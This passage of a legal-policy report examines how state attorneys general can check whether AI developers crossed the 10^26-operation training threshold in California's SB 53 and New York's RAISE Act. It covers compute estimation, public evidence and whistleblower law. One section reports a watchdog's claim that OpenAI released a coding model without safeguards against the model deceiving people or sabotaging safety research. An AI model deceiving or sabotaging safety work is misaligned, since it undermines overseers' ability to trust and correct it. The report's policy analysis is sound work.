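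A chip's design determines its peak speed. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) calculates the H100's peak by multiplying its 132 processing units by 4,096 operations per cycle and 1.83 billion cycles per second, which gives 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second with 16-bit numbers. The peak is twice as high with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise. The Commission, like the state acts, counts operations in every format equally, so a developer that moves to 8-bit numbers can perform up to twice as many countable operations in the same chip time.

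An expert can't use a utilization figure without knowing which peak it was calculated from. Pedersen and colleagues, who work at NVIDIA, followed a training run on 6,144 chips that normally mixed several number formats but sometimes switched to 16-bit numbers alone. The chips performed about as many operations per second either way, yet the reported utilization rose after each switch because the 16-bit peak is lower. An expert who multiplied a 16-bit utilization figure by an 8-bit peak would get twice the correct answer.

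Utilization is also the input that outsiders are least likely to know. Epoch AI prefers to count from the model when it can, for this reason, and in one Epoch AI analysis only 22 models had utilization estimates at all. The published figures vary a good deal:

| Source | Kind of training | Utilization |
|---|---|---|
| Sevilla and colleagues | Recommended assumption for large language models, 2022 | 30% |
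| Epoch AI | Typical large runs | 30–50% |
| European Commission | Assumption in its worked examples | 50% |
| Pedersen and colleagues | Average of 608 training jobs on H100 chips | 25% |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | Pretraining, averaged over the steps it ran | 18% |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | Later training on passages of about 512,000 tokens | 8% |

The measured figures are lower than the assumed ones. They come from one research group's jobs and one company's model, so they do not show that leading developers' figures are equally low. But an attorney general who assumed 50% could overstate training compute by a factor of two or more.

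Idle time causes a separate error. Beam's pretraining took 21.9 days on Reflection's 6,144 chips, but Reflection used the cluster for other purposes for 1.7 of those days, and the run had to recover from 103 interruptions. Only 77% of the period went to steps that survived into the final model. The 18% utilization figure covers only the time when the chips were executing steps. Applying it to the full 21.9 days gives 4.7 × 10^24 operations, about 40% more than the count from the model. The right correction is smaller than that gap, because some of the lost time went to steps that the chips performed and later had to repeat, and those probably count.

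### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning complicates both methods. The model first writes an attempt, which takes about 2 operations per active parameter for each token, the same as reading a token. Training on the attempt takes the usual 6, so *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses 8 operations per parameter per token. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) adds 2 more if the developer also runs each attempt through a reference model for comparison. If the developer discards an attempt without training on it, only the 2 operations for writing it count.

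A developer's logs may not cover all of this. *Planner-R1* (2025) explains that VERL, a software package for reinforcement learning, reports utilization only for the step that updates the weights, not for writing the attempts or running the reference model. A developer that added up the reported figures in good faith would miss at least a quarter of the operations.

The hardware method is harder to apply to reinforcement learning because a utilization figure from pretraining is a poor guide to utilization there. Chips that are generating text spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, and *History Rhymes* (2025) found that generation took 84% of the time in one reinforcement learning run and 91% in another. The model's attempts also differ in length, so chips that finish early sit idle. In one step, the first chip to finish was idle for about 76% of the generation phase.

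Older estimates often left this stage out. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) did so on the grounds that fine-tuning was hard to estimate and only a small fraction of pretraining. That is no longer a safe assumption. Reflection used about 10,500 chips for about four weeks on Beam's main reinforcement learning run, which is more than twice the chip time of its pretraining. At the chips' 16-bit peak, reinforcement learning would have matched pretraining at a utilization of only about 6%. (Beam is far below 10^26 operations at any realistic utilization.)

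### Margins of error

Epoch AI grades the compute estimates in its database by confidence. It expects nine out of ten "confident" estimates to be within a factor of 3 of the true figure, "likely" ones within a factor of 10, and "speculative" ones within a factor of 31. It grades its GPT-4 estimate as speculative because the estimate relies on secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of the run. Even when a confident estimate is 10^26 operations, the true figure could be anywhere from 3.3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26. Epoch AI also records fine-tuning compute in a separate column, so its main figure for a model may leave out operations that the state acts count.

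The European Commission expects much more of developers, who have the records. A developer may choose any method, provided that in its best judgment the estimate is accurate to within 30%, and must document its assumptions, method and uncertainties. A developer that sells a large model in Europe should therefore already have a written estimate, which would be very useful for a state to obtain.

The two state acts have no such tolerance. If a court borrowed the Commission's 30%, any estimate between about 7.7 × 10^25 and 1.43 × 10^26 would be consistent with a true total on either side of the threshold. But the Commission was setting a standard for honest reporting, under a law with a threshold ten times lower, and not deciding how to treat a developer whose records show that it crossed the threshold by 5%.

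### A hypothetical developer

Suppose a developer reports 7.2 × 10^25 operations for a model with 150 billion active parameters and 80 trillion training tokens. The arithmetic is correct, since 6 × (1.5 × 10^11) × (8 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^25, and the developer did not use recomputation. But the developer left out the reinforcement learning it ran on 50,000 H100 chips for 30 days, which very probably counts toward the threshold.

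Thirty days is 2.592 million seconds, so the 50,000 chips had 1.296 × 10^11 chip-seconds. At the 16-bit peak of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second, they could have performed 1.28 × 10^26 operations on their own, which is more than the threshold. Whether the developer crossed the threshold then depends on utilization. The amounts below are in units of 10^25 operations, so the threshold is 10.

| Utilization in reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | Total with pretraining |
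|---|---|---|
| 11% | 1.4 | 8.6 |
| 20% | 2.6 | 9.8 |
| 25% | 3.2 | 10.4 |
| 30% | 3.8 | 11.0 |

The total crosses the threshold at about 22%. At 25%, the true total exceeds the developer's reported figure by 3.2 × 10^25 operations, and that 44% gap is well outside the Commission's tolerance.

Small errors in the other inputs change the utilization at which the total crosses the threshold. If the developer's pretraining figure is 5% too high, that utilization rises to about 25%. If the chips were idle or doing something else for three of the thirty days, it rises to about 24%. These ranges leave the state's expert little room for error, though what they mean for the burden of proof is a legal question.

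A utilization of 25% matches the average that Pedersen and colleagues found for ordinary training jobs, but it is probably too high for reinforcement learning. On Beam, Reflection used roughly four chips to write attempts for every one that trained on them. If the hypothetical developer did the same, and trained once on every token the model wrote, then the training chips performed three-quarters of the operations but made up only a fifth of the chips. For all 50,000 chips to average 22%, the training chips would have needed to run at about 82% of their peak, far above any of the published figures. If they ran at 40%, which would be a good result, the average across all the chips would be about 11%, and the total would be only 8.6 × 10^25 operations.

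The state could respond that if the developer divided its chips evenly between generating text and training, the training chips would need to run at only 33% for the total to reach 10^26. The developer may also have discarded most of the text the model generated. With the four-to-one division and training chips at 40%, the total still reaches 10^26 if the model generated about five tokens for every one used in training. These are questions of fact that the developer's records should resolve. Without those records, an expert who assumed 25% would be guessing at the number on which the case depends.

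### Checking one method against the other

The two methods have different weak points, so each can expose mistakes in the other. At full speed, the hypothetical developer's pretraining would have taken about 20 million GPU-hours. If the cluster's logs show 72 million GPU-hours (50,000 chips for 60 days), the implied utilization is 28%, which is unremarkable. If they show 150 million, it is only 13%, and the state should ask what else the chips were doing. The developer may have left some tokens out of its count, or the run may have had technical problems. The same calculation also gives about 13% for Beam's pretraining, largely because of the interruptions that Reflection describes.

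Comparing the hardware and model figures is not an independent check if both come from the same formula. For Beam, the hardware method gives 3.6 × 10^24 operations after allowing for lost time, within about 8% of the count from the model. But Reflection calculated its utilization by multiplying active parameters by 6, as the model method does. The agreement shows that the chips, days and tokens are consistent with one another, but it could not reveal a wrong parameter count, because the same error would appear in both figures.

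Counters built into the chips provide a more independent check. NVIDIA's monitoring software records how much of the time a chip's matrix-multiplication circuits are active and how fast the chip is running. Pedersen and colleagues estimate utilization without any information about the model by multiplying the share of time the circuits are active by the ratio of the chip's actual speed to its maximum. In one job on 288 chips, the training software reported 54% utilization, while the counters indicated 26%. The training software's calculation used a size for the model's experts that was much too large, which overstated the operations by a factor of about three.

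In tests on single matrix multiplications, the counters usually read one or two percentage points high, because chips also process the zeros that software adds to fill out incomplete blocks. For the hypothetical developer, a reading of 25% would still put the total above the threshold after that correction, but 23% might not. The counters also include recomputation, which the 6-per-parameter formula leaves out, so an expert has to decide how to treat it before comparing the two totals.

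### Records that would settle each input

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that existing threshold laws provide no independent technical way to check a developer's compute figure. A state therefore has to reconstruct the figure from records the developer kept for its own purposes.

| Input | Record that would settle it | Mistake to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | The model's configuration file | Counting every expert, or leaving out part of the model |
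| Training tokens | Batch size and the number of completed steps, from the configuration and saved checkpoints | Using the size of the data set and ignoring repeats |
| Tokens in reinforcement learning | Logs from the servers that wrote the attempts and the software that trained on them | Ignoring discarded attempts |
| Chips and time | The scheduler's record of which job had which chips, and the log of crashes and restarts | Counting idle chips as working, or training chips as serving customers |
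| Peak speed | Chip model and number format | Using the peak for a different format |
| Utilization | Chip counters | Accepting a figure that rests on a faulty count of operations |

Large training runs tend to produce such records because engineers need them to keep the run going. Beam's checkpoints stored the software's position in the training data so that it could resume after a crash. On-call engineers recorded the time of every failure and restart in a shared logbook, and the software recorded what each machine was doing at each step. Reflection exported those timing records to Datadog, an outside monitoring service, so a developer may not hold the only copy.

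The scheduler's records deserve the most suspicion because they depend on how someone labelled each job. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a developer that claims to use 80% of its data centre for serving customers and 20% for training, when the whole facility is working on one large training run. The state could check the labels against the logs of customer requests, which should account for the computing power labelled as serving customers.

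For the hypothetical developer, the token logs from reinforcement learning are the first records to get, because with them there is no need to estimate utilization. At 8 operations per parameter, each token that the model both generated and trained on took 1.2 × 10^12 operations. The developer had 2.8 × 10^25 operations left before the threshold, so it exceeded the threshold if reinforcement learning used more than about 23 trillion such tokens.

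## Finding grounds for suspicion in public information

The records that would establish a developer's total training compute are private, and an attorney general needs some reason to demand them from a particular company. Public information can provide that reason. It can also rule out some companies, so the office doesn't have to investigate every developer.

An investigator can do the first screen without estimating compute. A developer that thinks it is below the threshold will normally publish nothing, so the investigator can list the companies that offer large general-purpose models and earn more than $500 million a year, then cross off those that have published a frontier AI framework. The remaining companies are the ones to look at. They are unlikely to have explained why they haven't published a framework, since no developer was known by early December 2026 to have said publicly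 that its compute keeps it outside SB 53.

### What developers disclose

Developers often release a new model with a model card or technical report that describes how they built and tested it. These documents are the best public source when they include the inputs to either of the standard formulas. Epoch AI calculated from the parameter count and data set size of Meta's Llama 3.1-405B that training it took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, and labels the figure high-precision.

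Even a partial disclosure can show that a model fell below the threshold. According to OpenAI's model card, training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100-hours. At 40% utilization, that is 3 × 10^24 operations with 16-bit numbers or 6 × 10^24 with 8-bit numbers. Even at their full 8-bit speed, the chips could have performed only 1.5 × 10^25 operations in that time, so an investigator doesn't need to know which number format OpenAI used. The one serious doubt is whether the reported hours include reinforcement learning as well as pretraining.

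Makers of closed models, whose weights stay private, usually disclose much less, but a state may still learn from their disclosures where to find records. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it said it had trained the model on Microsoft Azure supercomputers, so a state would know to ask Microsoft, the cloud provider, for records.

Executives and company spokespeople sometimes compare a model's training compute with another model's, or give a rough training cost. Inflection, an AI company, stated that its Inflection-2.5 model used "40% of the compute of GPT-4". Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used 2.1 × 10^25 operations, which implies 8.4 × 10^24 for Inflection-2.5. That figure depends on the GPT-4 estimate, which is speculative. Epoch AI also used Anthropic's comments that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to estimate a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 operations, the top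 of which equals the state threshold.

An investigator should also consider when an executive made the statement, because a company had commercial reasons to boast about the size of its training runs before the acts and now has a legal reason to play them down. The most useful statements give specifics, such as the number of chips and the length of the run, which the state can check against other records.

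### Money and electricity

An investigator can estimate operations from a dollar figure using the price of a GPU-hour and the chips' utilization. For pretraining, Epoch AI assumes a price of $1.50 to $3 and utilization of 15% to 35%. On those assumptions, 10^26 operations on H100-class chips with 16-bit numbers would cost between $120 million and $560 million. Training with 8-bit numbers could halve the cost, and newer chips may reduce it further. A developer that has only ever spent $20 million on compute is therefore very unlikely to have crossed the threshold, while one that spent $200 million on a single run may or may not have crossed it.

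The largest developers spend far more than this. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Performing 10^26 operations would cost only about 6% of that, even at the high end of the range. But a company's total spending also covers serving customers and running experiments, most of which probably don't count toward any one model's training compute. By Epoch AI's estimate, most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. OpenAI's commitment to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026 is equally weak evidence about any particular model.

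Securities filings also describe the company as a whole. Their figures are fairly trustworthy, because a publicly traded company has to report its capital spending and major purchase commitments and risks liability for misstating them. But they don't show how the company divides its computing power. An analyst at Epoch AI guesses that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, uses slightly under half of Google's AI computing power, and Google's total can't be used to check that guess. A privately held developer may file nothing comparable, but a publicly traded cloud provider may disclose a large contract with it.

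Data centers are hard to hide, and Epoch AI tracks them through satellite images and permits, which can indicate a site's power capacity and when it was built. Power capacity gives a rough limit on the number of chips. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Epoch AI multiplies this by 1.82 to account for the rest of the server and by 1.08 for cooling and other overhead, for a total of about 1.4 kilowatts per chip. A 100-megawatt site could therefore run about 73,000 H100s. At 30% utilization, they would perform 10^26 operations in about 54 days.

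That calculation is most useful for checking a developer's account. If a company claims that it never had more than 5,000 chips but occupied a 100-megawatt site during the run, the state could reasonably ask why it needed a site that large. The calculation can't show what the chips were doing. The largest data center that Epoch AI lists, built by Amazon for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. It could perform 10^26 operations in under six days at 30% utilization, but it could also be used all year to answer customers' questions.

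The owner of a data center isn't necessarily the one using it. SpaceX, which now also develops AI models, rents some of its data center capacity to Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI. A developer that owns no data center can cross the threshold on rented chips, so a lack of permits in its name doesn't show that it stayed below it.

### Inferring compute from benchmark scores

When a developer discloses neither the size of its model nor its hardware, outsiders can try to estimate the training compute from the model's scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Epoch AI collects scores on several benchmarks for models whose training compute is known, and fits a curve for each benchmark showing how scores rise with compute. It then uses each curve to find the compute that corresponds to the model's score, and takes the median of these estimates.

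Epoch AI tested the method by holding out models with known training compute and estimating their compute without using the known values. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval for the error of 1.1 to 5.0. The estimate for DeepSeek-v2 was 4.6 times too high, and the one for the largest Llama 3 model was about a third too low. Epoch AI calls such estimates fairly speculative.

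If an estimate of 10^26 could be wrong by a factor of five either way, the true figure could be anywhere between 2 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^26. To be reasonably sure a model was above the threshold, a state would need an estimate of about 5 × 10^26. This assumes the method is as accurate for very large models as for smaller ones. None of the individual test results Epoch AI lists is for a model above 3.8 × 10^25 operations, so the method had not been tried near the threshold.

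The method is also biased against developers of newer models. As training methods improve, a new model can get the same score with less compute, so a curve fitted to older models will overstate how much it used. Epoch AI declined to infer a figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro for this reason. It also declined to apply the method to reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Their scores depend partly on the compute they use when answering, which neither state act counts, so the method is close to useless for new reasoning models.

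A model with higher scores than its predecessor did not necessarily take more compute to train. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 as the successor to GPT-4.5, and it outperformed GPT-4.5 on many tasks, including coding. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 very likely took less compute to train.

This happened because developers changed how they use their compute. Until 2024, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training (the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that come afterward). The techniques behind reasoning models then made post-training much more productive. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these techniques let a developer get the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its illustration, a developer could now spend $22 million in total to match a model that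 once needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. OpenAI applied the new techniques to a smaller model because, under pressure from competitors, it didn't have time to apply them at GPT-4.5's scale.

This is also an outside estimate. OpenAI has not confirmed it, and Epoch AI says the exact numbers are uncertain. But a developer's lawyer could cite it against any claim that a better model must have used more compute. GPT-4.5 is another example. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer for *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than an Anthropic model that the article describes as smaller.

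Spending, like scores, would have misled an investigator, because GPT-5's final training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's even as spending grew. OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, and Epoch AI thinks the total compute for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5.

The article predicted that the pattern would reverse with GPT-6, because post-training compute was growing too fast to remain a small part of the total. If so, scores and compute may rise together again. An investigator still couldn't tell from a score whether a particular developer had found a way to reach it with less compute. A high score is therefore little more than a reason to ask a developer how it trained the model.

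### Models near the threshold

The first model that Epoch AI estimated above 10^26 operations was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025. By the middle of that year, Epoch AI had identified 33 models above 10^25, the EU threshold, of which it put two above 10^26. These were the largest with a published estimate, in units of 10^25 operations, so the state threshold is 10:

| Model | Developer | Estimate | Epoch AI's label |
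|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | xAI | 46 | High-precision |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 15 (probably 5 to 20) | Speculative |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 6.4 | Low-precision |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | Meta | 5.2 (still in training) | High-precision |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google | 5.0 | Low-precision |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 5.0 | Speculative |

Grok-3 is the hardest of these to reconcile with Brookings' statement that no current model meets the threshold, because its estimated training compute is more than four times the threshold and Epoch AI is relatively confident in that estimate. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.5 could each be on either side of the threshold. GPT-4.5 has the lower figure, but the $200 million in Epoch AI's illustration would buy between 3.6 × 10^25 and 1.7 × 10^26 operations under the price and utilization assumptions above.

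Eight of the 33 models, all from OpenAI or Google, had no numerical estimate: GPT-4.1, o1, o3, Gemini 2.0 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three video generators. Epoch AI placed them above 10^25 operations mainly because of their performance and the hardware available to their makers. Its ranges for models whose training compute is undisclosed can be very wide. For Sora Turbo, one of OpenAI's video models, Epoch AI assumed a range of 10^24 to 10^26 operations, with a one-in-five chance that the true figure is outside it.

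The list is more than a year old, and by early December 2026 no newer count of models above 10^26 had surfaced, only forecasts. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 by the start of 2027, with about 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast between 45 and 148 by the end of 2028. A state can use these numbers to plan its staffing, but not as evidence about any particular developer.

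The 2027 projection also leaves out models that the acts could reach. Epoch AI counted only publicly known models that are notable, for example because they are highly cited or widely used. A model that a company uses only internally would be missing, although SB 53 covers it if it is large enough. This may partly explain why the largest training run known to Epoch AI is still Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. Epoch AI's overview page lists Grok 4, a model from July 2025, alongside survey data from July 2026. Unless the entry is out of date, none of the models from the year in between had a larger training run that outsiders could estimate.

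Disputes over coverage will probably involve developers that were slightly behind the leaders, because a company with one model far above 10^26 gains little by disputing another. In mid-2025, Epoch AI's estimates for models from Mistral, NVIDIA and ByteDance included several at about 2 × 10^25. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year, so a developer at that level would have reached the threshold by mid-2026 if it had kept pace. Many developers don't keep pace, and no public information establishes that any of these three has misclassified itself, so the trend only suggests where an investigator might look first.

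### How an outside accusation reaches the attorney general

An attorney general's staff don't have to do all this research themselves, because anyone can write to the office about a suspected violation. The office then decides whether to pursue it. SB 53 also requires California's Office of Emergency Services to take reports of critical safety incidents from the public, but a doubtful compute figure does not count as one.

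The closest thing to a precedent is a February 2026 accusation by the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, that OpenAI had violated SB 53. The accusation concerned OpenAI's compliance with the act, not whether the act covered OpenAI. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the group objected to the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had classified as a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project claimed that, because of that classification, OpenAI's own safety framework required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

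OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". It called the wording of its framework ambiguous, and said the extra safeguards were necessary only when a model combined high cybersecurity risk with the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed the model lacked that ability, but acknowledged that it had no definitive test for it. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI couldn't prove this and should have clarified any ambiguity before the release.

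The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing state laws, including those on AI, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The article doesn't report whether the Midas Project filed anything with the office. An outside group may therefore never learn whether its accusation had any effect, and a developer that hears nothing can't assume it isn't under investigation.

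A group that suspected a developer of misclassifying itself would have a harder job than The Midas Project, which could compare OpenAI's published safety framework with its published safety report on the model. A developer that claims to be below the threshold may have published neither, so the group would have to provide a compute estimate itself. To be useful to an attorney general, the group should give the estimate's range of error and list which computation it counted. An estimate of 3 × 10^26 based on chip counts and dates would deserve a close look, but one of 1.2 × 10^26 based on benchmark scores would justify little more than a letter asking the developer how it did its calculation.

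A public accusation can still help an investigator if the developer answers it. OpenAI's reply committed the company to a particular reading of its framework, which an investigator could test against the company's internal documents. A developer accused of crossing the threshold might similarly defend itself by giving a compute figure or explaining what it left out of its count. If it declined to comment, the state would learn little from its silence, because developers of closed models routinely keep their training compute secret.

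## Using information from employees

An employee may know what outsiders can only estimate, such as how many chips a training run used, how long it lasted and the compute total in the planning spreadsheet. SB 53 added sections 1107 to 1107.2 to California's Labor Code to protect some employees who come forward. The legislature wrote these sections for reports about dangerous models, and they fit an employee's report about compute less well.

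### What SB 53 protects

Section 1107.1 prohibits a frontier developer from retaliating against a "covered employee" for giving information to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with authority to investigate the problem. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information shows either a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53's transparency chapter. A tip about compute falls in the second category, because a large frontier developer with no published framework is violating that chapter.

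An employee who reports a missing framework doesn't have to show any danger, and so avoids the part of the law that critics dislike most. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objects that an employee reporting a catastrophic risk has to show a danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

The developer also can't lawfully use a contract, such as a confidentiality agreement, to stop a covered employee from making a protected disclosure to the attorney general's whistleblower hotline. Under section 1102.7, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*, the attorney general's office must keep the caller's identity and the employer's name confidential during its initial review. A call alone also can't start a limitation period, which gives the state some time to check a tip.

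If the developer retaliates, the employee can sue. The employee must first prove, by a preponderance of the evidence, that the report contributed to the dismissal or other punishment. The developer must then show by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have done the same thing anyway for legitimate reasons. Employers can still win. SHRM's *Terminated Employee Cannot Bring Whistleblower Retaliation Claim to Trial* describes a case in which a California appeals court applied a similar test, from the state's general whistleblower law, and ruled for Sacramento County against an analyst the county had dismissed.

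A court can also order temporary relief while the case continues, and an appeal does not suspend the order. The final remedies are less certain. Luskin points out that the chapter authorizes attorney's fees but doesn't mention back pay or compensatory damages.

### Employees who know the compute total

A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The people who know the compute total often have roles outside that definition. Engineers who run the training cluster know how many chips each computing job had, finance staff see the cloud bills, and procurement staff negotiate the chip reservations.

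Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes the definition of a covered employee as unclear. Read narrowly, it covers only a laboratory's safety team, or only part of that team. Read broadly, it could include anyone who works on information security, because critical safety incidents include some thefts of model weights. A cluster engineer who controls access to the weights could therefore argue for coverage, but a procurement manager would have little basis for doing so.

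The chapter does not cover contractors, although developers often use them for important work. According to the California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of SB 53 would have protected contractors of large developers as well as employees.

### The circularity in SB 53

Section 1107.1 binds only frontier developers. Suppose a company claims that its largest model took 8 × 10^25 operations to train, and fires an engineer who told the attorney general that the true figure was 1.3 × 10^26. To win under section 1107.1, the engineer would probably have to prove that the company is a frontier developer, which means proving the compute total when the employer holds the records.

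The engineer could reply that a reasonable belief in a violation includes a reasonable belief that the company is covered. SB 53 also directs courts to construe it liberally, and in *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's, Inc*, Liu (2023) explained for a unanimous California Supreme Court that it reads the Labor Code in favor of employees. But the developer has the stronger textual argument, because "reasonable cause" in section 1107.1 describes what the employee believes about the information, while "a frontier developer shall not" describes who the employer is.

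Temporary relief may be easier to get, because the court needs only reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred. An engineer with a credible calculation might return to work months before anyone proves the total training compute.

The same problem affects the chapter's other protections. A frontier developer must tell covered employees about their rights, and a large one must also give them an anonymous internal channel for reports. A company that considers itself below the threshold will probably do neither, so its staff may never hear of the chapter. If such a company does notify its staff, an investigator should ask why. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI counted only xAI and OpenAI as publicly known frontier developers, so employees at almost any other developer would first have had to prove that the chapter covered their employer.

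If a retaliation suit went to judgment and the court found that the company used more than 10^26 operations, the attorney general could argue in a later penalty case that this finding binds the company. But Luskin notes that SB 53 permits arbitration agreements, so a private arbitrator might decide the question and the state might learn nothing.

### How far section 1102.5 helps

California's general whistleblower law, Labor Code section 1102.5, predates SB 53, which expressly preserves it. Section 1102.5 applies to every employer and to employees in any job. According to the text on FindLaw, it protects employees who report information to a government agency if they have reasonable cause to believe the information discloses a violation of a state or federal statute. This protection is available to both the cluster engineer and the procurement manager, and neither has to prove that the employer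 is a frontier developer.

An employee's report still has to concern a violation, and there is none if the company is below the threshold. A recent decision makes this much less of a problem. In *Contreras v. Green Thumb Produce*, a worker claimed that his employer broke the Equal Pay Act by paying him less than colleagues who did similar work. He was wrong about the law, because the act covers only pay differences based on sex, race or ethnicity (Ettinger, 2025, *Employee bringing a whistleblower retaliation claim under Labor Code section 1102.5(b)*). A jury found for him, the trial judge overturned the verdict, and the Court of Appeal restored his claim in December 2025. According to CDF Labor Law (2025), an employee can be mistaken about the law, the facts or both and still be protected.

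That reasoning suits compute disputes. Suppose an engineer calculates a total of 1.05 × 10^26 operations, including 2.5 × 10^25 for synthetic data, and a court later decides that synthetic data doesn't count. The true total is then 8 × 10^25, so the company never violated the act. The engineer was wrong about a question on which lawyers could reasonably disagree, so section 1102.5 should still apply.

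The employee's belief has to be objectively reasonable, as Plaintiff Magazine (2026) stresses, and it can't rest on a law that doesn't exist, according to Manatt's *Reasonable—But Incorrect—Belief Can Support Whistleblower Claim in California*. An accountant who multiplied a chip count by a run length has a reasonable basis, but one who noticed only that the new model was very good probably doesn't. Close cases may go to a jury. In a dispute over an environmental assessment, the Ninth Circuit (2022), a federal appeals court, held that a trial judge was wrong to rule as a matter of law that an employee had no reasonable cause.

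| Informant | What they may know | Section 1107.1, if the employer is a frontier developer | Section 1102.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher | Planned models and their size | Yes | Yes |
| Security engineer | Where the weights and logs are | Arguable | Yes |
| Cluster engineer | Chips, dates and utilization | Probably not | Yes |
| Finance or procurement staff | Chip reservations and cloud bills | No | Yes |
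| Independent contractor | Any of these | No | Probably not |

The last column has two qualifications. A worker supplied by a labor contractor may be able to treat the developer as an employer, because section 1102.5 includes some "client employers". Section 1102.5 also does not apply to an employer's action against an employee who violates the confidentiality of trade secrets or of communications with the company's lawyers, an exception that section 1107.1 lacks. For staff outside the safety team, section 1102.5 therefore solves the job-title and coverage problems, but the developer can still argue that the compute total was a trade secret.

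### Trade secrets and the federal immunity

The developer's argument would be plausible. Trade secret law protects information that is valuable because competitors don't have it, and chip counts and run lengths may well qualify.

A federal statute, 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), removes much of the danger. Congress enacted it in 2016 as part of the Defend Trade Secrets Act. It gives an individual immunity from criminal and civil liability under any federal or state trade secret law for disclosing a trade secret, on these conditions:

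- The individual makes the disclosure in confidence.
- The recipient is a federal, state or local government official, or an attorney.
- The sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

An engineer who privately tells the attorney general's office how many chips a run used should meet all of the immunity's conditions, but one who gives the figure to a newspaper or posts it online does not. The immunity isn't limited to employees, so it also protects contractors, and it can apply even if the company turns out not to be a frontier developer.

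The federal immunity covers only liability under trade secret law, so a developer might still sue for breach of a confidentiality agreement, though it would have to explain why a court should enforce a promise to hide a suspected violation from the state. The immunity also doesn't excuse breaking into files that the employee had no right to open, and it doesn't itself protect the employee from being fired. If the developer fires a finance manager and relies on the trade secret exception in section 1102.5, the manager could argue that a disclosure immunized by federal law doesn't violate trade secret confidentiality. That seems the better reading, since otherwise an employer could defeat the whistleblower law by labeling evidence of its own violation a trade secret. But a court might disagree, so a cautious employee would see a lawyer first, and the immunity covers that conversation too.

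The state has to be careful about sharing what employees give it. California's Civil Code usually privileges statements made in official proceedings, but not when someone deliberately discloses a trade secret to a competitor or its representative without the owner's permission, according to Justia's *2023 California Code* (2023). An outside expert who also consults for a rival laboratory would therefore be a poor choice to check an engineer's figures for the attorney general.

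### New York and federal law

The amended text of the RAISE Act from the New York State Senate (sections 1420 to 1429) contains no whistleblower protections. Section 1424 preserves rights and remedies under other laws, so employees still have the protection of the state's general whistleblower statute, Labor Law section 740.

Section 740 protects an employee who discloses to a public body a practice that the employee reasonably believes violates the law or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Like California's section 1102.5, it applies whether or not the employer is a frontier developer. Section 740 is broader because it also covers former employees and individual independent contractors, so a contractor who managed a training cluster could use it. A successful plaintiff can recover lost pay and get the job back.

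An employee who goes to a public body must usually have made a good-faith effort to notify the employer first, which would warn the developer before the state had asked it to preserve evidence. The section makes exceptions where the employee reasonably believes that a supervisor would destroy evidence or conceal the practice, or where the supervisor already knows of the practice and the employee reasonably believes that the supervisor won't correct it. An employee who relies on an exception should write down the reasons before contacting the public body.

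New York's attorney general may also receive reports from people who work in California. Section 1107.1 gives them little protection, because it covers reports about SB 53 and, read in context, "the Attorney General" means California's. Section 1102.5 is more promising. It refers to violations of a "state" statute and to disclosures to "a government or law enforcement agency" without naming a state, so a San Francisco engineer could argue that it covers a report to New York about the RAISE Act. A developer would answer that California's legislature meant only California statutes and agencies.

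Senator Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. According to Luskin, the bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report AI security vulnerabilities or violations in good faith, and would void arbitration agreements. It would close the contractor gap for reports within its scope, but may not cover a report that a developer has miscounted its operations under a state statute.

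### What a useful tip contains

An investigator can do almost nothing with a tip like "The company is over the threshold and everyone here knows it." The informant may be right, but the state can't check the claim or base a document request on it.

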